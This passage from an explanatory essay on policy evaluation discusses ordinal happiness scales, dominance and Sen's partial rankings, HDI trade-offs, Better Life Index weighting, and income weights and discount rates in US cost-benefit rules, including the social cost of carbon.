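If the three answers in a happiness survey score 1, 2 and 3, group A averages 2.10 and group B 2.05. If "very happy" scores 5 instead of 3, group A averages 2.50 and group B 2.75. Both scorings keep the answers in the right order, and nothing in the survey shows which scoring is correct.

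People who give the same answer may also differ in how happy they are. Economists often deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and then estimating the curve's mean and spread. Bond and Lang show that this cannot settle the ranking unless both groups have exactly the same spread. For example, let h stand for happiness, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1 in group A, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2 in group B. Group A is happier on average. But a researcher could equally well measure happiness as eʰ. That keeps every person in the same place in the order and is consistent with the same survey answers. The mean of eʰ is

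e^(mean + variance/2)

which is about 3.0 for group A and 3.4 for group B, so now group B is happier.

This holds even if everyone uses the answer categories in the same way. In an earlier version of their paper, Bond and Lang found that several well-known results depend on the choice of scale. These include the Easterlin paradox, the finding that people in a country do not become happier as it grows richer, and the finding that American families became happier when the government helped them move out of poor neighbourhoods. In the published paper, they tested nine areas of happiness research and found none in which the data could rank the groups without an assumption about the scale.

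*A Happy Probability* replies that researchers should ask how close the steps between answers are to equal, since small differences may not matter in practice. Larroulet Philippi uses probability theory to argue that averages of ordinal answers can be evidence about which group is better off, and that this requires weaker assumptions than critics suppose. Even if some scale would reverse a ranking, that scale may be unlikely.

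This reply helps more when the difference between groups is large. In the example, group B overtakes group A once the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is more than a third larger than the step below it, which is plausible. A group C with 60 percent not too happy, 19 percent pretty happy and 21 percent very happy would overtake group A only if the upper step were more than fifty times the lower one. Average satisfaction can therefore probably show that people in Finland are more satisfied than people in a country at war. It is much less reliable for comparing one government with the previous one, because those differences are usually small.

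Researchers could compare medians instead, because stretching the scale never changes which person is in the middle. But a median doesn't reflect how miserable the least happy people are.

Even if satisfaction could be measured perfectly, it would not be the right measure of everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a contented slave who has all she desires. She might report high satisfaction, but most people would not conclude that her society had treated her well.

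### Mixed claims

Researchers testing the claim that unemployment reduces well-being first have to decide what well-being is. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls this a mixed claim, meaning an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. "Low-tax states are freer" is also a mixed claim. In an edition of the Mercatus Center's state ranking, Ruger and Sorens call freedom "a moral concept" and define it roughly as being able to pursue one's ends without unjust interference, so applying their definition requires deciding what is unjust.

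The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted scientists to avoid value judgements by asserting only conditional claims, such as "If well-being is life satisfaction, then unemployment reduces it." Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose which definitions to study. Scientists can't adopt the public's definition, because the public disagrees. They can't study every definition either, since some traditions hold that well-being is knowledge of God or a meditative state. Leaving the choice to philosophers would waste what scientists have learned. Developmental psychologists, for example, came to regard attachment as essential to a child's well-being after seeing what happened to orphans in institutions.

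These are good reasons for scientists to help choose definitions, but weaker reasons to give up conditional statements in political argument. In the five-person example, both sides can accept the statement "If prosperity means median income, the country became poorer."

Alexandrova sees two main dangers in mixed claims. One is imposition, in which scientists use a conception of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. The other is inattention, in which they fail to notice that they have made a value judgement. She quotes a British Treasury economist who exclaimed, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

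She proposes three rules. First, researchers should state the value judgements in their measures. Second, they should check whether the result holds under rival definitions, because if it does, the disagreement over definitions doesn't matter. Third, if the result doesn't hold, scholars, researchers, officials and a representative sample of the people affected should deliberate together about which measure to use.

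To show why the second check matters, she cites a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, which found that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their day-to-day emotions. In 2023 Kahneman and two other researchers revised the second finding, concluding that emotional well-being also keeps rising with income for most people. It took this new data to show that the definitions conflict less on this question than they had seemed to.

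Ruger and Sorens follow the first rule well. They publish their data, their weights and their philosophical starting point. Without these, nobody could work out that a multiplier of ten fails in their own example. Applying the second rule shows where their results are fragile, since Texas can rank sixth or last depending on which kind of freedom is measured. But a socialist and a libertarian who had both read the full method would still disagree about whether paid family leave makes people freer.

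Only the third rule could lead them to a common measure. Alexandrova's example is the UK Office for National Statistics, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 what a measure of national well-being should include. The office settled the experts' disagreement largely by including as many items as it practically could, from life satisfaction to life expectancy. That works until some items improve while others get worse, and then people have to decide how much each one matters.

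Alexandrova holds that a measure which survives such scrutiny is objective in a procedural sense, because people chose its values through an open and legitimate process. She admits that the exercise is expensive and may not succeed. Procedural objectivity does not prove that the chosen values are right. Someone who believes that well-being consists in knowing God can object that the resulting list leaves this out. She may accept the list as the outcome of a fair procedure, but other people's preference for it gives her no reason to think it correct.

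## When one policy is better on every count

Some comparisons need no agreement on weights. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In the running example, policy B scores 6, 7 and 8 on health, prosperity and liberty, while policy C scores 5, 4 and 4. B therefore dominates C, and the difference between their weighted totals is

V(B) − V(C) = w₁ + 3w₂ + 4w₃

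Weights are never negative and add up to 1, so this difference is always above zero. Someone who cares almost entirely about health ranks B above C, as does someone who cares almost entirely about liberty. Policy A, with scores of 9, 5 and 4, also dominates C. The two tie on liberty, so a person who gave liberty all the weight would be indifferent between them, but A scores higher if every weight is positive.

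Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove that a ranking holds under every set of weights only if the winner is at least as good on every criterion, a condition called dominance. If the winner were worse on any criterion, putting all the weight on that one would reverse the ranking. Dominance also still holds if the scales are stretched in any way that keeps scores in the same order, and nobody has to say how many points of health are worth one point of liberty. It can therefore rank policies even if the goods have no common scale.

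Foster and his co-authors looked for dominance in the Human Development Index, which gives equal weight to health, education and income. In the 2004 data, one country dominated the other in 69.8 percent of pairs. If the three criteria were unrelated, the figure would be about 25 percent. The actual figure is much higher because healthy countries also tend to be rich and well educated.

Among the ten top-ranked countries, however, only 4 of the 45 pairs showed dominance. Australia beat Sweden on all three criteria and led by 0.006 in the total score. Ireland led Canada by the same total margin but trailed on health. Moving five percentage points of weight to health from each of education and income would put Canada ahead. Rival parties in one country probably resemble Ireland and Canada more than they resemble a rich country and a very poor one.

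### Better for everyone

Dominance over criteria is easy to confuse with a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, but a policy can pass one test and fail the other. *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2008) describes the Pareto principle as dominance in which each person's welfare takes the place of a criterion.

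Suppose the prosperity scores of B and C are averages over three groups of equal size:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

B still dominates C on the three criteria, but the third group is poorer under B. Unless better health or more liberty makes up for that, moving from C to B is not a Pareto improvement. A policy can also be a Pareto improvement without dominating. If everyone would gladly accept a slightly shorter life for a much higher income, a policy that offers this exchange is a Pareto improvement even though it lowers average health.

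### Keeping what every weighting supports

In *The Idea of Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2009) proposes a method for people whose rankings differ. They keep the comparisons shared by every ranking that survives critical scrutiny and leave the other pairs unordered. Sen calls the resulting partial ranking the intersection of the rankings. In the example, weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give the order A, B, C, and equal weights give B, A, C. The intersection puts both A and B above C and leaves A and B unranked against each other.

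That is often enough for a decision. In a later lecture, *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which is one that no other option is better than. A and B are both maximal, but neither is optimal. A government that can't decide which of them is better still has good reason to adopt one of them rather than C. Sen compares holding out for an optimal option to the mistake of Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't work out which of two haystacks was better.

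Sen uses partial rankings to argue that people can identify clear injustices without a theory of the perfectly just society. His main target is John Rawls, who thought that people ignorant of their own place in society would unanimously choose one set of principles of justice. Sen doubts that they would, and thinks that they don't need to. Adam Smith would probably have left more room for markets than Mary Wollstonecraft, but both could agree that slavery should end. People can also condemn famine in a prosperous world, or the torture of prisoners, while disagreeing about the right tax on petrol. *The Idea of Justice* argues that "we do not need a unique set of weights" to reach such verdicts.

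None of these cases is strictly a case of dominance. Taxpayers pay for famine relief, and abolition took away what slaveholders claimed as property, so someone who gave those losses all the weight would oppose both. Sen accepts that his verdicts therefore depend on ruling out some weightings. He wants the impartial arguments that survive public debate to support the same verdict, and he doesn't expect every slaveholder to consent.

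A review in La Vie des idées (2010) objects that if diverse people need not converge on Rawls's principles, it is unclear why they should converge on ending famine or untouchability. Sen can fairly reply that agreeing on one comparison takes much less than agreeing on a whole set of principles. But the shared comparisons may not include the ones he cares about. If a weighting that gives slaves no standing is admissible, the intersection no longer ranks abolition above slavery. Excluding that weighting is surely right, but it requires a moral judgement that outcome statistics can't supply.

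### Partial agreement on weights

Ruling out some weights can also settle the contest between A and B. Since w₂ = 1 − w₁ − w₃, the difference between their totals is

V(A) − V(B) = 3w₁ − 2w₂ − 4w₃ = 5w₁ − 2 − 2w₃

For any given weight on health, A does best when liberty gets no weight. The difference is then 5w₁ − 2, which is positive only if w₁ is above 2/5. A does worst when liberty gets all the remaining weight (w₃ = 1 − w₁). The difference is then 7w₁ − 4, which is positive only if w₁ is above 4/7.

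| Weight on health | Winner |
|---|---|
| Below 2/5 | B, however the rest is divided |
| Between 2/5 and 4/7 | Depends on how the rest is divided |
| Above 4/7 | A, however the rest is divided |

At a health weight of 0.5, for example, A wins if liberty's weight is below 0.25 and B wins if it is above. If everyone gives health a weight of at least 0.6, they can choose A without discussing the other two weights.

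Modest agreement about the other criteria also helps. If everyone accepts that prosperity and liberty should each get at least 0.2, the range of health weights that leaves the answer open shrinks from 0.40–0.57 to about 0.48–0.51. Seth and McGillivray take this approach to the Human Development Index, assuming people agree on the lowest and highest acceptable weight for each component. In the earlier study, Foster and colleagues found that keeping each weight between a quarter and a half raised the share of settled pairs from 69.8 to 91.8 percent. Among the top ten countries, it raised the number of settled pairs from 4 to 21, out of 45.

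Rankings can become inconsistent if each country uses its own weights, though that may seem fairer. Suppose the North gives health a weight of 0.6 and the South weights all three criteria equally. In the North, A beats B. The South's version of A scores 0.1 higher than the North's on every criterion, and its version of B scores 0.1 lower, but B still wins there by 6.9 to 6.1. By dominance, the South's A is better than the North's A, and the North's B is better than the South's B. So the North's A beats the North's B, which beats the South's B, which beats the South's A, which beats the North's A.

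Pattanaik and Xu prove that this problem is general. If trade-offs vary with context, and a tiny change in outcomes never overturns a clear preference, then dominance produces a circular ranking. Someone who compares living standards across cultures by each culture's own values has to give up either dominance or consistency. Sen's method avoids the circle by allowing both sets of weights everywhere, but it leaves A and B unranked in both countries.

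### Adding a criterion

Dominance always depends on the list of criteria. Suppose C lets local people run their own affairs and scores 9 on self-government, while B hands power to distant officials and scores 3. The difference between B and C becomes

V(B) − V(C) = w₁ + 3w₂ + 4w₃ − 6w₄

where w₄ is the weight on self-government. If the other three criteria share the remaining weight equally, C wins once self-government gets more than 4/13 of the total, or about 31 percent. Adding a criterion can destroy dominance in this way, but it can't create dominance between two policies that each already do better on something.

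Merging criteria can hide trade-offs and so make one option appear to dominate another. Foster and his co-authors tested an environmental index of 149 countries at several levels of detail. With ten separate criteria, one country dominated the other in 1.5 percent of pairs. When the same data were combined into two broad criteria, the figure was 47.4 percent. When a policy is said to be better on every count, it therefore matters how many counts there were and what went into each.

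In the 2004 data, Iceland was ahead of the United States on both health and education, so it dominated for anyone who cared only about those two. Americans had higher incomes, so neither country was better on every count once income was included. Iceland still ranks higher overall unless income gets more than about half of the total weight, assuming health and education split the rest equally.

The same difficulty affects one of Sen's examples. He argues that if people agree that several schemes for universal health coverage are more just than the American status quo, they can reject the status quo without first ranking the schemes. The argument is valid, but many Americans did not accept its premise. Some legislators also considered the size of the public sector, and the status quo could be better by that criterion.

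Whether one policy dominates another also depends on whose outcomes count. If B achieves its scores by sending polluted water across a border, it may dominate C when only citizens are counted but not when foreigners are included. Sen argues that an assessment of justice in one country has to consider people elsewhere, because the country's actions can affect them enormously. Among other examples, he cites how the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed the lives of many millions of people in Afghanistan, Iraq and beyond.

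### Leaded petrol

Removing lead from American petrol came close to being better on every count. In March 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules cutting the limit to 0.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, an analysis by the EPA economists Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), put the benefits for 1985 at $700 million more than the costs, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Evidence*. This was largely because people would spend less on medical care and car maintenance. Since much of the gain was money saved, the case did not depend heavily on putting a price on health. Health also improved. The Environmental Defense Fund (2011), a campaign group, reports that lead levels in American children's blood fell along with emissions.

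There was some doubt about older engines, which relied on lead to protect their valves. Congressional auditors looked into the matter because a congressman had asked about farm machinery. According to their report, GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), the EPA concluded from three studies of motor vehicles that such engines needed 0.04 to 0.07 grams of lead per gallon, less than the new limit allowed.

Even so, the policy was not a Pareto improvement. The companies that made lead additives lost business, and tried in 1978, 1982 and 1985 to reverse the phase-down. The national totals also concealed losses to some households. Argonne National Laboratory's study of how the EPA proposal to reduce leaded petrol would affect minority and low-income households found that low-income and Hispanic households with vehicles were more likely than average to own ones that needed leaded fuel, so their costs would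 be comparatively high. Someone who counts every restriction on buyers and sellers as a loss of liberty could also deny that the policy was better on every criterion. But to oppose it on balance, they would have to give that loss, or the losses of these households and companies, more weight than children's health and the overall savings combined.

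## Where weights come from and how they change rankings

Few policies come as close to being better on every count as taking lead out of petrol. Most give up some of one good to get more of another, so the verdict depends on how much weight each good gets. The people who set the weights often don't say what trade-offs the weights imply, and may not have worked them out. The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, is a well-studied example.

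The HDI is a composite index, a single score that combines several outcome statistics with chosen weights. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the current formula:

HDI = (H × E × I)^(1/3)

H, E and I are scores for health, education and income, each from 0 to 1. The health score is (LE − 20)/65, where LE is life expectancy, so a country scores 0 at 20 years and 1 at 85. The income score is ln(Y/100)/ln(750), where Y is yearly income per head in dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. This score runs from 0 at $100 to 1 at $75,000. Because of the logarithm, doubling income adds the same amount to the score whether a country starts at $1,000 or at $20,000. The education score combines two measures of schooling.

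UNDP now multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, which gives their geometric mean. Until 2010 it used the arithmetic mean, (H + E + I)/3, so a rise of 0.1 in the income score always offset a fall of 0.1 in the health score, however low the health score was. The geometric mean gives a lower result than the arithmetic mean when the scores are uneven. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gets 0.5 under the old formula and 0.36 under the new one.

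### What a year of life is worth in the HDI

Any index that includes both income and life expectancy implies a trade-off rate between them, which is how much of one good an assessment would give up for one more unit of the other. If education stays the same, the HDI stays the same as long as H × I does. Losing one year of life expectancy lowers H by a fraction 1/(LE − 20), and gaining one dollar raises I by a fraction 1/(Y ln(Y/100)). The number of dollars per person per year that makes up for one lost year of life expectancy is therefore

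Y ln(Y/100) / (LE − 20)

In a country with an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60, this is 1,000 × 2.303 / 40, or about $58. The table compares this rate with the one the arithmetic mean would give on the same scales.

| Income per head | Life expectancy | Value of one more year, geometric mean | Value of one more year, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 60 | $58 | $102 |
| $3,806 (Benin in 2023) | 60.8 | $340 | $390 |
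| $50,000 | 80 | $5,180 | $5,090 |

On these scales, a year of life is worth about 10 percent of income in every country under the arithmetic mean. Under the geometric mean, it is worth less than that wherever the income score is below the health score, as in Benin.

Income above $75,000 adds nothing to the formula's score, and nine countries, including Norway and Singapore, were above that level in 2023. In those countries, no rise in income can make up for even a day of lost life expectancy.

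The economist Martin Ravallion, who then directed research at the World Bank, calculated these rates for the 2010 index in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011). A year of life expectancy was worth 51 cents in Zimbabwe, less than 0.3 percent of average income, $5.51 in Liberia, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income was only 460 times the poorest's. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents a year and shortened life expectancy by a year would have raised the country's score. Zimbabwe's value was so low because its income was barely above the bottom of the scale then in use, where the logarithm is close to zero.

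Ravallion (2010), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, also found the index's valuation of schooling unreasonably high. Schooling still counts heavily in the current formula, although health and education have equal weights. In Benin, one more year of average adult schooling raises the HDI by about as much as three more years of life expectancy.

Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the UN's Human Development Report Office, replied that Ravallion had misread the index. He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning people's ability to lead lives they value, not how much a society should value income or longevity for their own sake. An extra dollar adds far more to capabilities in a poor country than in a rich one, so a year of life is equivalent to fewer dollars there. He also defended the geometric mean, arguing that a country should put more emphasis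 on health after an epidemic than before, which the old formula didn't allow for.

The new formula does place a higher value on an extra year of life where life expectancy is lower. If life expectancy in the $1,000 country fell from 60 to 40, the value of one more year would double to $115. But a very low income can easily outweigh this effect, which is why the value for Zimbabwe is 51 cents.

Ravallion, in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that a trade-off rate is just the ratio of two weights, so nobody can object to the old formula's assumptions about substitution and also call it a mistake to calculate the new formula's trade-offs. This seems right, since the score can rise while people die younger even if it is called a measure of capabilities. Ravallion preferred an alternative index by the economist Satya Chakravarty. But *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*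 finds that the HDI produces more sensible rankings, although Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs.

The economist Sudhir Anand objected that a year of life should count the same for rich and poor. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, replies that an extra year is worth more to a person who can live it in comfort. He adds that the HDI scores each country separately and doesn't show which country should get help first. Someone who gives priority to the worst off can still put saving lives in Zimbabwe ahead of saving lives in Italy. This is a good answer to Anand, but it answers Ravallion less well, because his example concerns a choice within one poor country, Zimbabwe, where hardly anyone would have given up a year of life for an extra 51 cents a year.

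### The formula matters as well as the weights

The 2010 reform changed the HDI's trade-offs while leaving the three weights equal. The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking. In the running example, policy A scores 9, 5 and 4 on health, prosperity and liberty, and policy B scores 6, 7 and 8. If health gets a weight of 0.53 and the other two criteria share the rest equally, A wins by weighted sum. With a weighted geometric mean and the same weights, B wins, because A's low liberty score lowers its result more.

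Amendola, Gabbuti and Vecchi (2021), in *On Some Problems of Using the Human Development Index in Economic History*, examine Italy under Fascism, when civil and political rights collapsed. They keep the data, components and weights fixed and change only the parameter for how easily one component can make up for another. Depending on the value they choose, the index shows Italians' well-being either improving or falling dramatically. They conclude that with the HDI "anything goes", though they allow that historians could agree on a narrower range of values for the parameter.

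### How far a country can climb

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, instead lets users of its Better Life Index decide how important each of 11 topics is, including housing, income, safety and work-life balance (OECD, *What's the Better Life Index?*). Users give each topic a whole-number weight from 0 to 5.

Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz (2016), in *Rank-optimal weighting*, asked how high each of 36 countries could rank if someone chose the weights in its favour. For each country, their program searches for the weights under which it ties with or beats as many others as possible. If several sets of weights give the same best rank, the program picks the one with the biggest lead over the next country down. Each ranking applies the same weights to every country.

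In the 2014 data, 19 of the 36 countries could come first.

| Country | Rank with equal weights | Best possible rank | Weights that achieve it (all others 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12 | 1 | Safety 5; education 3; income, environment and work-life balance 2 each; jobs 1 |
| Spain | 21 | 1 | Health 5; work-life balance 4 |
| Poland | 26 | 1 | Safety 4; education 2 |
| Mexico | 35 | 7 | Life satisfaction only |

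Chile was fairly weak on everything and could rise no higher than 21st. Most of the winning sets of weights are extreme, with weight on only about three topics on average. Germany's lead was only 0.01 on a ten-point scale. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that a minimum weight for every topic would better fit the idea that a good life has many parts, but they did not test one.

Kasparian and Rolland (2012), in *OECD's "Better life index"*, report more reassuring results for an earlier edition with 34 countries. They found that 16 countries could come first under some set of weights. But when they drew more than 430 million sets of weights at random, Canada, Australia or Sweden came first 96 percent of the time. Of 528 pairs of countries, 262 stayed in the same order whatever the weights, and in only 33 did each country rank higher about half the time.

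Rankings are stable when the components rise and fall together. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013), in *Composite Indices*, link this stability to Kendall's tau, which is the share of country pairs that two criteria order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. With two criteria and no ties, a tau of 0.6 means that 80 percent of pairs have the same order on both, and no choice of weights can reverse those pairs.

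Random weights, however, understate how much committed people disagree. Eleven weights drawn independently tend to balance out. Under Kasparian and Rolland's method, fewer than one draw in three million gives any single topic more than half of the total. The weights that put Poland first give safety two-thirds. The 96 percent figure therefore shows that the top of the ranking holds up under moderate disagreement. It is weak evidence about the rankings of voters who care mostly about one thing, and such voters are common in politics.

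### Sources of weights

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli point out that choosing the HDI's three dimensions and giving them equal importance are both normative decisions, even though equal weights look neutral because nobody seems to have chosen them. Equal weighting assumes that all the items on the list matter equally, so whoever writes the list sets the weights. In an equally weighted index of health, income and education, splitting health into physical and mental health raises health's share from a third to a half.

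The scales also act as hidden weights. Moving the bottom of the HDI's life-expectancy scale from 20 to 30 years would raise the value of a year of life expectancy in the $1,000 country from $58 to $77. In the Better Life Index, the worst country on each indicator scores 0 and the best scores 10, however small the gap between them. Kasparian and Rolland found that Mexico scored 0 for leisure time although its people had only about two hours a week less than those in the best countries.

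Some researchers derive the weights from the data. *Global Ease of Living Index* (Selvaraj, Panat and Chandra, 2025) uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of indicators that captures as much of the variation in the data as possible. Indicators that contribute more to the variation get more weight, so using the result to judge how well people live assumes that those indicators also matter more. If almost every country in a sample had abolished child labour, its abolition would get almost no weight, because it would hardly vary between countries.

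Economists often prefer to base weights on what people would pay. GDP does this by using market prices to add up cars and haircuts. Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, considers market prices defensible weights for national income if markets are complete and competitive, although measuring welfare would still require an adjustment for inequality.

Reductions in the risk of death have no listed price, so economists infer one from surveys or from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not on what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

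This method assumes that what people would pay is the right measure of how much something matters. It therefore gives richer people more influence because, as Ravallion notes, they can afford to spend more to live longer. US agencies avoid part of this problem by applying an average value to rich and poor alike, but the result still depends on what that value is. The Medicaid expansion cost an estimated $5.4 million per life saved, so it passes a cost-benefit test at the agencies' usual value but would fail at $5 million.

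Public surveys avoid the link to wealth by giving every respondent an equal say. That is itself a value judgement, since it counts a hasty answer as much as a considered one, and it doesn't settle whom to ask. The OECD invites users to share the weights they chose. Scientific American's *How where you live affects the life you prefer or not* notes that an early analysis of these weights used only English, and that people who fill in such surveys tend to be educated and to have a computer. This may explain why education ranked so highly. Also, someone who says that health is twice as important as income has not specified how many dollars a year of life is worth.

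Experts may know more about the consequences of choosing particular weights, but using their weights means trusting their values as well as their knowledge. In 2011 Ravallion described how the World Bank used an index that its own staff compiled to divide cheap loans among poor countries. Governance got a weight of 0.68, while economic management, structural policies and social inclusion shared 0.24. Researchers could test the Bank's reason for these weights if it was that well-governed countries make better use of loans, but not if it was that good government matters more than social inclusion for its own sake.

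Elected governments can also set weights, by law or through appointed officials. Using these weights assumes that winning an election gives a government the right to decide for everyone, including children, foreigners and future people, who had no vote. The weights change when the government does, as they did in the United States in 2023 and 2025.

### Rich and poor

US agencies estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations under a White House document called Circular A-4. In 2023 the Biden administration revised it for the first time in twenty years. One change concerned income. As McKenney, in *Updating Circular A-4*, explains, an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, and income weights build this into the analysis. A common formula is

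weight = (reference income / person's income)^ε

where ε sets how quickly the value of a dollar falls as income rises. Suppose a rule gives $100 a year to each of a million people who earn $20,000, and costs $150 a year to each of a million people who earn $80,000. If every dollar counts equally, the rule loses $50 million a year. With a reference income of $40,000 and ε = 1, the poorer group's dollars count double and the richer group's count half. The rule then brings weighted benefits of $200 million against weighted costs of $75 million. It passes for any ε above about 0.3.

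Leaving out income weights is also a choice, because it sets ε to zero. The usual defence is that if benefits exceed costs, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. An economist writing in The Regulatory Review points out that this compensation almost never happens, so someone still has to judge whether the gains to one group justify the losses to another.

Specialists disagreed about the revision. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, an account by one of the nine reviewers, reports that most of them thought basic parts of the changes on discounting, distribution and scope were ill-advised. By contrast, Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many agencies could apply income weights.

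### Future people

At a yearly discount rate of r, a harm t years from now counts for 1/(1 + r)^t of its size. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 told agencies to use both 3 and 7 percent. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the 2023 draft proposed a default of 1.7 percent and that the final version set it at 2.0 percent.

| Discount rate | Present value of $1 million of harm in 100 years |
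|---|---|
| 7% | $1,150 |
| 3% | $52,000 |
| 2% | $138,000 |
| 1.7% | $185,000 |

The change from the draft to the final version alone reduced the harm's present value by a quarter. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that the 2023 rates fall over time, from 2.0 percent for effects before 2080 to 1.1 percent for those after 2163, so very distant harms count for more than at a constant 2 percent.

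One reason for discounting is that future people will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. The same argument supports income weights today, and anyone who accepts it for future generations needs a reason to reject it among people alive now. Another reason, to which Stern gave very little weight, is that the future comes later.

The White House based its proposed discount rate on the return on long-term government debt. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* objected that choosing a rate is an ethical decision, and that drawing a number from a hat would be just as scientific. The first point is right, but the second goes too far, because the return on an investment is relevant if a government could invest the money instead and pass on the proceeds. But interest rates can't show whether people born in a hundred years have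 a weaker claim than people alive now.

### Foreigners and the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon depends on the weights given to harms at different times and in different countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* defines such figures as monetary estimates of the economic impact of emitting one more ton of a gas. Federal agencies have used them since 2008. The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules* reports that the figure has ranged from $42 to $190 per ton. A rule that costs $100 for each ton of carbon dioxide it prevents would fail a cost-benefit test at $42 and pass at $190.

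A ton of carbon dioxide warms the whole planet for a long time, so people who are not American or not yet born bear much of the harm. According to the essay in The Regulatory Review, when the first Trump administration replaced President Obama's plan for power plants, it rejected the weight the plan gave to foreign countries and future generations but did not dispute the climate science. Opponents who called this a denial of science were therefore partly attacking a difference in values. The 2023 circular moved the other way and, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, set out when agencies may count the global effects of their rules.

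The second Trump administration went further than the first. In May 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) told agencies that they would need to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Any estimates should follow the 2003 circular and count only effects within the United States, unless the law required otherwise. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that this revoked the Biden-era figure of $190.

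Clark gives two reasons for leaving out the dollar figures. One is that Americans should come first. This is a judgement about whose welfare counts, and people can openly accept or reject it. The other is that the figures are too uncertain and would mislead the public. This argument is weaker because an omitted harm counts as zero in a total that includes only dollars, and zero is a poor estimate unless the effect is about as likely to be a benefit as a harm.

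The new policy soon affected a major decision by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which in February 2026 repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and its formal finding that these gases endanger public health. The EPA claimed that Americans would gain as much as $1 trillion over 25 years. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in August, estimates that the repeal for cars and other light vehicles alone will cost society at least $700 billion by 2050. In December, Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) reported a similar net loss of $670 billion.

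Only part of this gap comes from weights. The EPA left out the cost of climate change, arguing that the repeal's effect on global temperature would be smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Resources for the Future replies that the small effects of many policies add up. But the EPA also counted only the first two and a half years of drivers' fuel savings, on the theory that drivers dislike fuel-saving technology enough to cancel out the rest, which evidence can test. It left out the effects on local air quality as well. In November Resources for the Future estimated that the extra air pollution from repealing the car and power plant standards would add about $780 billion to the losses.

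Pope (2026), in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*, reports that a state governor's new energy plan still refers to the social cost of carbon. At the federal level, however, EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), an October analysis of changes to the rules for oil and gas wells, summarises the economic gain in dollars in one table and the increase in emissions in another. To judge whether the gain is worth the extra emissions, readers have to decide for themselves how many dollars to assign to each ton.

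## Values that resist being weighed

Putting a dollar value on a ton of carbon assumes, as every weighted sum does, that enough of one good can make up for a loss of another. With weights of 0.6 on health and 0.2 each on prosperity and liberty, gaining a third of a point of health offsets losing a point of liberty. Many critics of such sums want different weights, but some philosophers think no weights would be right. Some of them hold that liberty comes first, however large the gains in other goods. Others hold that nobody may do certain things to people, whatever good would result, or that some goods have no common scale.

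### Liberty first

Under lexical priority, one criterion comes first, and no gain in a lower criterion can outweigh a loss in it. Dictionaries order words this way, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same. In the running example, A scores 9, 5 and 4 on health, prosperity and liberty, B scores 6, 7 and 8, and C scores 5, 4 and 4. If liberty comes first, B beats A by 8 to 4, however high A's health score is. A and C tie on liberty, and A comes second because it scores higher on both health and prosperity.

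No set of weights reproduces this rule. Suppose a policy D scores 10 on health, 10 on prosperity and 7.99 on liberty. The liberty-first rule puts B above D because B scores a hundredth of a point higher on liberty. A weighted sum would agree only if liberty had more than 99.7 percent of the weight, assuming health and prosperity share the rest equally. If D trailed by only a thousandth of a point, liberty would need more than 99.97 percent. Giving liberty all the weight would always put B first, but it would treat A and C as equally good.

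Policy D also shows the problem with such a simple rule. Hardly anyone would give up four points of health and three of prosperity for a hundredth of a point of liberty, especially since liberty scores are rarely that accurate.

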